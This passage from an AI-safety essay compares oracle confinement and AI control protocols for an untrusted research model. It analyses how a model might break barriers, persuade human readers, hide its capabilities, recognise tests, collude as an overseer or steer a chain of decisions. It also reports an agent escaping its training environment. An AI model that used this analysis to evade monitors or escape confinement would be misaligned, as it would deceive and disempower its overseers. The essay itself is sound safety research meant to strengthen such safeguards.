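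Which index to watch depends on what the untrusted model will do. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index includes more coding and other tasks that require a model to act, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. Tasks that require acting are clearly more relevant for a model that runs experiments. Public figures also leave out the models that matter most to a company's own staff. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's chart includes three unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the last of these scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

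No index measures the capability gap between trusted and untrusted models in units that mean the same thing at every level. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of someone whose chance of beating you at a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. The essay points out that these two rises aren't equal gains in mathematical ability. On the Elo scale, however, each is about 174 points. A 400-point gap between two weak models may therefore be quite unlike a 400-point gap between two strong ones, even if the formula gives the same chance of winning. The essay adds that two indices can accelerate together because they share a measurement flaw, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

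Measurement may also be getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), a report for METR, covers the abilities that an untrusted research assistant would use.

The newest models are probably pulling ahead of models of a given age faster than they did a few years ago. It is less certain whether they are pulling ahead of trusted models, because these series don't show which models a company trusts or how long it took to trust them. A laboratory could track this itself by recording when it accepted each overseer and how every new pair of models performed on the same detection test.

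### Proposals to limit the gap

Companies could agree to slow the development of leading models instead of trying to keep up with them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most of the methods behind modern AI draw on an intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a model to predict a very large body of text. He therefore proposes that developers use perplexity as a measure for common safety standards. Companies would adopt limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

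On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve, and that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In effect, this limits the capability gap, since it depends on both the overseers and the system they oversee.

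OpenAI argues that companies need shared rules so that careful ones don't fall behind. It says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its isolated training environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. But its proposal doesn't give a number for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the text so far, because a company could agree to all of it without changing its plans. It would no longer be fair if the companies wrote down in advance what they had to be able to monitor, and how well.

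Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss and offered to work on shared measures. He wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and he considers loss an excellent research tool. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

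The first objection is the most serious for control. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If a laboratory used GPT-4o to oversee o3, a measure based on loss would show almost no gap, even though o3 was much more capable.

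Gaming would also be hard to detect. Companies usually want their models to score well, but under a limit they would want a model to look weaker than it is. A company could leave text like the test material out of training, so that the model predicted the test badly but did everything else as well as before. Mowshowitz notes that even without cheating, differences in training data and in how models divide text into pieces make scores hard to compare between companies. He still thinks every company should publish its scores, because changes in one company's scores over time are informative even if they can't be compared with another company's.

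The push towards reinforcement learning could leave companies with models that are no weaker but harder to trust, since this kind of training has its own alignment problems. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that companies could use the time below a limit to find better training methods. The first model after the limit rose might then be a much bigger jump than the one the limit had delayed. A year's pause followed by two years' progress at once would be worse for an overseer than no pause, unless the company had used the year to establish trust in a better overseer.

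A limit tied to monitoring would avoid several of these problems. Before using a stronger model, a company would have to show that its current overseers catch a stated share of planted misbehaviour by that model, whatever mix of pretraining and reinforcement learning produced it. If o3 was harder to oversee than GPT-4o, such a test would have shown it. But the test would still depend on the stronger model really trying to get past the overseers, which is harder to ensure as models get better at recognising tests.

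## Which assumption fails first

The laboratory can design its barriers, readers and checkers for its current model, but each relies on an assumption that a more capable model might break. The table lists the five most important assumptions and the safeguard that mainly relies on each.

| Assumption | What it depends on | How it fails | Warning | Protection left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The barrier holds (oracle, and the machines that run control's checkers) | The model's hacking ability against a fixed obstacle | Usually all at once, through a flaw or a forgotten connection | Little, unless staff track hacking skills and keep searching for flaws | Any separate barrier behind the broken one |
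| The reader is not persuaded (oracle) | The gap between the model and the people who read its answers | Through concessions and errors that each look reasonable | Some, if a colleague reviews requests and rechecks answers | The barrier, and any decision the reader can't make alone |
| The restriction stays in place (oracle) | How much research it costs, and how hard competitors push | Staff add tools, or run code without reading it | A list of permissions shows new tools but not unread code | Whatever checks the laboratory has added by then, perhaps none |
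| The trusted model is trustworthy (control) | Evidence about its goals | The laboratory promotes a hostile model to overseer | Almost none | Older overseers, people and the barrier |
| The trusted model is able enough (control) | The gap between it and the untrusted model | It misses a growing share of misbehaviour, or suddenly most of it after a jump in progress | Good if progress is steady, because tests with planted misbehaviour show the decline | The share it still catches |

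The model may persuade the reader to loosen a restriction or to accept a wrong answer about her research.

Control has both the most and the least graceful failures in the table. If a trusted model slowly falls behind, the laboratory can watch its test scores drop, and the model still catches some problems. A hostile trusted model may catch nothing while its reports look normal. An oracle's failures mostly lie between these extremes. A reader's concessions leave a record that a colleague could examine, though a broken barrier may leave no trace.

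### Why readers may fall behind first

Armstrong and O'Rourke claim that their designs are safe at any level of intelligence. This is reasonable for the number of answers a low-bandwidth oracle can give, because a list of 32 answers stays the same length however large the capability gap is. But the laboratory's model writes free text, so its safety depends on the person who reads it. People get better at judging AI research slowly, if at all, whereas the laboratory can replace a trusted model with a better one once it has enough evidence to trust the new one.

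Suppose the untrusted model is now as able as the staff who read its answers and improves by r levels a year, and that the laboratory needs L years to certify a model as trusted. After t years, the model is r × t levels ahead of the staff. Once progress has been steady for long enough, it is only r × L levels ahead of its trusted overseer. The gap with the staff grows every year, while the gap with the overseer stays the same unless progress speeds up or certification takes longer. An oracle that people read may therefore become unsafe sooner than its defenders expect, and control may last longer.

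This is correct but incomplete, because a trusted model could check each answer for readers, and their judgement would then improve whenever that model did. The oracle would then rely on the trusted model much as a control protocol does. Readers can also refuse every answer that neither they nor a proof checker can verify, which keeps the laboratory safe but loses much of the research it wants. A control protocol also involves people, because somebody must decide what to do about each alarm. Their job is easier than the oracle reader's if the trusted model can show them which few lines to look at.

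The larger doubt is about certification. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* from August 2026 relies partly on experience with earlier models to argue that the company's models are unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment. The report acknowledges that a model's tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Experience with old models is good evidence about new ones that resemble them, so it is weakest after a large jump in capability, when the laboratory most needs a better overseer.

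Models are also getting better at recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the findings of an AI judge that examined transcripts of Anthropic's behavioural audits together with readings from inside the models. The judge concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test, and had let this shape a real choice, in 43% of its transcripts. The figure was 32% for Claude Opus 5 and about 35% for two models released in between. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how, or how much, this awareness changes a model's behaviour, so it is unclear how far to trust the audits.

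A company can also lose confidence in models it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the company's higher estimate of misalignment risk to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. If a company stopped trusting an AI overseer for such a reason, it would have to recheck the work the overseer had approved and any newer model it had helped certify. Oracle restrictions avoid the risk of a hostile AI overseer because a human reads the answers, although that reader may be slow and easily impressed.

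### Slow, fast and uneven progress

The order in which the assumptions fail depends on how fast AI improves and which abilities improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model and the staff who read its answers are both at level 10 today. The staff and the trusted model can each cope with a system up to four levels above their own. Certifying a trusted model takes a year, so the one in use is always last year's model. The barrier is ordinary software that stops anything below level 18. Until now, AI has improved by two levels a year.

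The table gives the time until each safeguard fails under four assumptions about how fast the model's skills improve. In the slow and fast cases, all skills improve together, by two or six levels a year. In the two uneven cases, either persuasion or hacking leads, improving by eight levels a year while the other improves by one. In these cases, persuasion determines how far the model is ahead of its readers, and hacking determines everything else.

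| What fails | Slow progress | Fast progress | Hacking ahead | Persuasion ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trusted model is no longer able enough | Never | 6 months | 4 months | Never |
| Readers can no longer cope | 2 years | 8 months | 4 years | 6 months |
| The barrier breaks | 4 years | 16 months | 1 year | 8 years |

The slow-progress case supports the argument about readers, who fall behind after two years, while the trusted model stays two levels behind indefinitely. The laboratory could start with an oracle while its staff can still judge the answers, and use those two years to gather evidence about possible overseers. However, "never" refers only to ability, and one hostile model that passed certification would end control's protection in any of the four cases.

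If progress is fast, control fails first. The gap between the trusted and untrusted models widens as soon as progress accelerates, while the people reading an oracle's answers still benefit from having started level with the model. Control could recover if the laboratory certified models in less than eight months, because the gap would then stay below four levels. But the laboratory would be shortening its tests when new models differ most from old ones.

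A sudden jump would be worse. If the next release were five levels better than the current model, neither the readers nor the trusted model could cope with it when it arrived. Only the barrier would hold, since the new model would be at level 15. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a similar weakness in training methods that use one generation of AI to give feedback to the next. If the newer generation is far more capable, the older one may not be able to judge it. The laboratory could still use such a model for machine-checked proofs, or let it choose from a short list, but should not act on its free-text advice until somebody could judge that advice.

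If the model's hacking ability grows faster than its other abilities, a year-old overseer soon stops understanding its attacks on software. Control is then very vulnerable, because the untrusted model runs code and its checkers depend on computers that might have flaws. An oracle behind ordinary software lasts somewhat longer in the example, but it also fails within a year. An oracle whose machine has no network hardware could last much longer, because better hacking can't give the machine a network connection. The laboratory would benefit from replacing software barriers with physical ones, even though this means giving up some of the model's tools.

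If persuasion improves faster than other capabilities, the order is reversed. Within months the oracle can manipulate its readers, even though the barrier around it would have held for years. Control does better because its checkers can inspect code and results without reading the model's explanation of them. It would lose this advantage if the people who review alarms discussed them with the model, so they should see the evidence but not the model's defence of its work. An oracle could recover some protection if it stopped answering in free text.

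The evidence doesn't clearly favour either uneven case. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every reported cybersecurity test, but a version with less safety training was slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 at planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign. This is a small difference between two models, and running a campaign differs from winning over one researcher. Scores on hacking benchmarks have risen quickly, while larger models persuade only a little better than smaller ones, which suggests that hacking is improving faster. But AI already persuades the public better than champion debaters do, so the assumption that the model starts level with the staff was optimistic. Persuasion could therefore break a safeguard sooner even if it improves more slowly.

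These dates leave out the possibility that staff will drop the restriction because it slows their research too much. That may happen before anything else in the table, and faster progress makes it more likely. Control is under the same pressure because every check takes time, but its managers can reduce the checks gradually and measure what they lose.

### Bostrom's view that confinement eventually fails

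Bostrom, who co-wrote the early paper on oracles, expects confinement to fail eventually. In his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), he grants that a box might make a superintelligence a little easier to control. But human hackers find bugs in secure software all the time, and they reach computers that are disconnected from the network by deceiving employees. A superintelligence should be better at both. "Sooner or later, it will out," he concludes. He thinks we therefore have to make an AI that shares human values, so that it is safe even after it escapes.

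In one of his examples, the AI could cause harm without escaping, by supplying the blueprint for an attractive technology with a hidden side effect, which people would then build. This is the hardest example for defenders of oracles to address, because the barrier works perfectly and the harm comes from a free-text answer. It is equally hard for a control protocol, whose overseers would have to notice the side effect in a design they don't fully understand.

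The word "eventually" makes the claim easier to defend but less useful to the laboratory. Any safeguard with a fixed chance of failing each year will fail if people use it for long enough. At 2% a year, the chance of failure reaches one half after about 34 years, but it is only 6% over three years. The annual chance would rise as models improved, so the real figures would be worse. Still, a laboratory that needs an oracle for three years can accept Bostrom's conclusion about superintelligence and reject the inference that its present barrier is worthless. In his talk, Bostrom illustrates how confinement could fail but does not estimate how soon.

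### Strategies that people can neither foresee nor detect

A more developed argument against relying on either safeguard comes from Carlsmith (2025), in an essay from a series on how to solve the alignment problem. He groups oracle restrictions and checking together as "option control", which means limiting what an AI can successfully do, whatever it wants. In his comparison with a prison, the checkers are the guards and the fixed restrictions are the bars. His argument against relying on them for superintelligence runs roughly as follows:

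1. To block a harmful strategy in advance, people have to think of it.
2. To stop a harmful strategy under way, people have to recognise it as harmful.
3. A capable enough AI will have some harmful strategies that people can neither think of nor recognise.
4. So people can't reliably protect themselves with restrictions and checks unless they have help from something more capable than they are.

Carlsmith finds the third step extremely plausible for superintelligence. He adds that people can fail at prevention even when they are as clever as their opponent. If one of two equally skilled thieves has to protect a painting from the other, he may be able to think of any particular way to steal it but still be unable to block them all. Recognising a theft in progress is much easier. This favours control protocols rather than a list of forbidden actions, because checkers only have to recognise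 what the model actually does.

Checkers also have to review enough of the model's actions, and do so soon enough. Carlsmith considers these practical difficulties that more computing power can greatly reduce. An oracle mostly avoids them, because its reader can take a week over an answer before acting on it. But extra time doesn't help a reader who wouldn't recognise the harm.

The first step is false for a yes-or-no oracle, because people can block a strategy they have never thought of by removing what it needs. Suppose the laboratory asks its model whether to switch to a new training method. The software accepts only "yes" or "no" and releases the answer at a fixed time, so the model can't send a message through its delays. The staff have already written down what they will do in each case. They don't have to imagine the model's strategies, because they have listed everything it can do.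 Carlsmith allows for such cases in a footnote, suggesting that it might sometimes be possible to build an environment that is secure from the ground up.

The argument still applies to the consequences of the answers. The new method might have a flaw that only the model can detect, in which case "yes" would be a harmful answer and nobody could tell. For a single question, a hostile answer can do no more damage than an unlucky coin toss, because the laboratory was already prepared to follow either plan.

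Over many questions, a hostile oracle can do much more harm than a coin. Suppose the laboratory makes 20 such decisions, each with one option that has a hidden flaw. A coin would have about a one in a million chance of choosing the flawed option all 20 times. A hostile oracle that could see the flaws would always do so. The staff could find nothing wrong with any single answer, yet end up with a research programme that bad luck would hardly ever produce. They can limit this danger by testing the result of each decision before they ask the next question, or by settling some questions with a real coin, but both measures make the oracle less useful.

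I think Carlsmith's argument is weak against an oracle that gives one restricted answer whose consequences people understand, and strong against free text or a long series of linked decisions. He could reply that he wasn't arguing against yes-or-no oracles, since he wants people to get the main benefits of an AI's abilities, and one bit at a time would deliver very few of them. That reply is fair, but it means that his disagreement with Armstrong and O'Rourke about this oracle is mostly over how useful a safe design has to be. Their low-bandwidth design keeps the number of possible answers fixed while the quality of the chosen answer can keep improving, which no control protocol can match, but it also leaves the laboratory's researchers doing nearly all the work.

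Carlsmith thinks restrictions and checks suit early systems best, because people may still be able to detect those systems' strategies and use their work to help build more trustworthy successors. For superintelligence, he thinks restrictions and checks would probably need trusted help that is itself superhuman. Even occasional access to such help would be a great advantage, even if it were slow and expensive. He is much more doubtful about using untrusted models as overseers, because they might work together against the laboratory. He would treat reliance on option control as temporary, and wants a mature science of shaping AI's motives before anyone builds a full superintelligence.

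Carlsmith's case for early systems depends on a period in which models are very useful but people can still detect what they do. He admits that models may have lopsided abilities, so a system well short of superintelligence might use undetectable strategies in the fields where it is strongest. The models of 2026 are lopsided in this way. Claude helped to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified, while agents running slightly older models wrote research papers that experts rejected. The period Carlsmith hopes to use may be nearly over for some kinds of work and last for years in others, so the laboratory can't use one overall score for its model to determine whether it has ended.

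### What combining the safeguards buys

If neither safeguard is reliable alone, the laboratory should probably use both. But adding the second helps much only if the two fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai illustrate this with ten protections that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

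The failures of real safeguards are partly correlated. Suppose an oracle restriction and a checker each miss 10% of harmful attempts. If their failures were independent, 1% of attempts would get past both. Now suppose that half of each safeguard's misses come from a shared weakness, so that 5% of attempts always get past both, and that the remaining misses are independent. The combined failure rate is then about 5.3%, more than five times as high, even though each safeguard still misses only 10% when tested alone.

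Some weaknesses would affect both safeguards. The machine that isolates the model and the machine that runs its checkers may use the same software, so one flaw could compromise both. One manager may be able to loosen the restriction and cut back the checks, so persuasion by the model or pressure from a commercial deadline could weaken both safeguards by influencing that one person. If a model has hidden how capable it is, the laboratory will have made both safeguards too weak. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. By Carlsmith's argument, a strategy that nobody can foresee or recognise would also get past both safeguards.

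Other failures can stay separate. For example, a hostile trusted model can't install network hardware in an isolated machine, and a tired reader doesn't weaken an automatic checker. The laboratory can keep such failures separate by using different software for each safeguard and putting different people in charge of each.

Dung and Mai's survey suggests that getting this independence will mean giving up some capability. In what they call an exploratory analysis, they compared seven methods of aligning AI against seven general ways of failing. The methods that fit easily into present training shared almost all their weaknesses. Scientist AI had fewer and mostly different ones, but its main weakness was that a system built that way would probably be less capable for some time. They didn't study control protocols or ordinary oracle restrictions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the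 same pattern seems likely in AI laboratories. A second checker from the same company is easy to add, but it probably has many of the first one's blind spots. An oracle restriction fails in other ways, though it limits what the system can do.

Combining the safeguards also makes checking more manageable. In the earlier example, people spent about 33 hours a day investigating false alarms about an agent's 10,000 daily actions. Suppose the laboratory moves that agent to an isolated machine, where only 500 of its daily actions affect anything outside. At the same rate, those actions cause ten false alarms a day, which take 100 minutes to investigate. The other 9,500 actions can wait for a slower check because their effects stay on the machine, which staff can wipe.

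A partial safeguard may also discourage a model from turning against its developers. In Carlsmith's account, an AI does this when it prefers its best option for doing so to its best option for cooperating. Suppose a model values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 10. It will try only if it expects to succeed more than 10% of the time. One safeguard that it could beat 20% of the time wouldn't stop it from trying. Two such safeguards with independent failures would leave it a 4% chance, so it would cooperate. If the same flaw defeated both, its chance would still be 20%. Carlsmith also suggests making cooperation more attractive, for example by keeping promises to models that report misbehaviour. This reasoning assumes that the model judges its chances correctly and that its goals can be weighed in this way, which nobody can yet confirm for an untrusted model.

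The laboratory could vary the mixture by task. It could let the model run its own data analysis, where the checkers do well, but only let it answer questions when the task is designing honesty tests, where the checkers do badly. When a new model arrives or the checkers' scores drop, the laboratory could move more tasks to the oracle.

This makes the oracle restriction useful even in a laboratory that relies mainly on control. Carlsmith notes that an alarm is most useful when people have something safe to do next, and that stopping an AI in the middle of a war, for example, could itself be dangerous. A research laboratory can much more safely withdraw the model's tools and go back to asking it questions while the laboratory investigates. Dung and Mai likewise recommend keeping some methods in reserve for when conditions change. This fallback works only if the researchers can still run their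 own experiments, and some may have forgotten how after a year of leaving that to agents. The laboratory could test this by withdrawing the tools for a week before an alarm forces it to.
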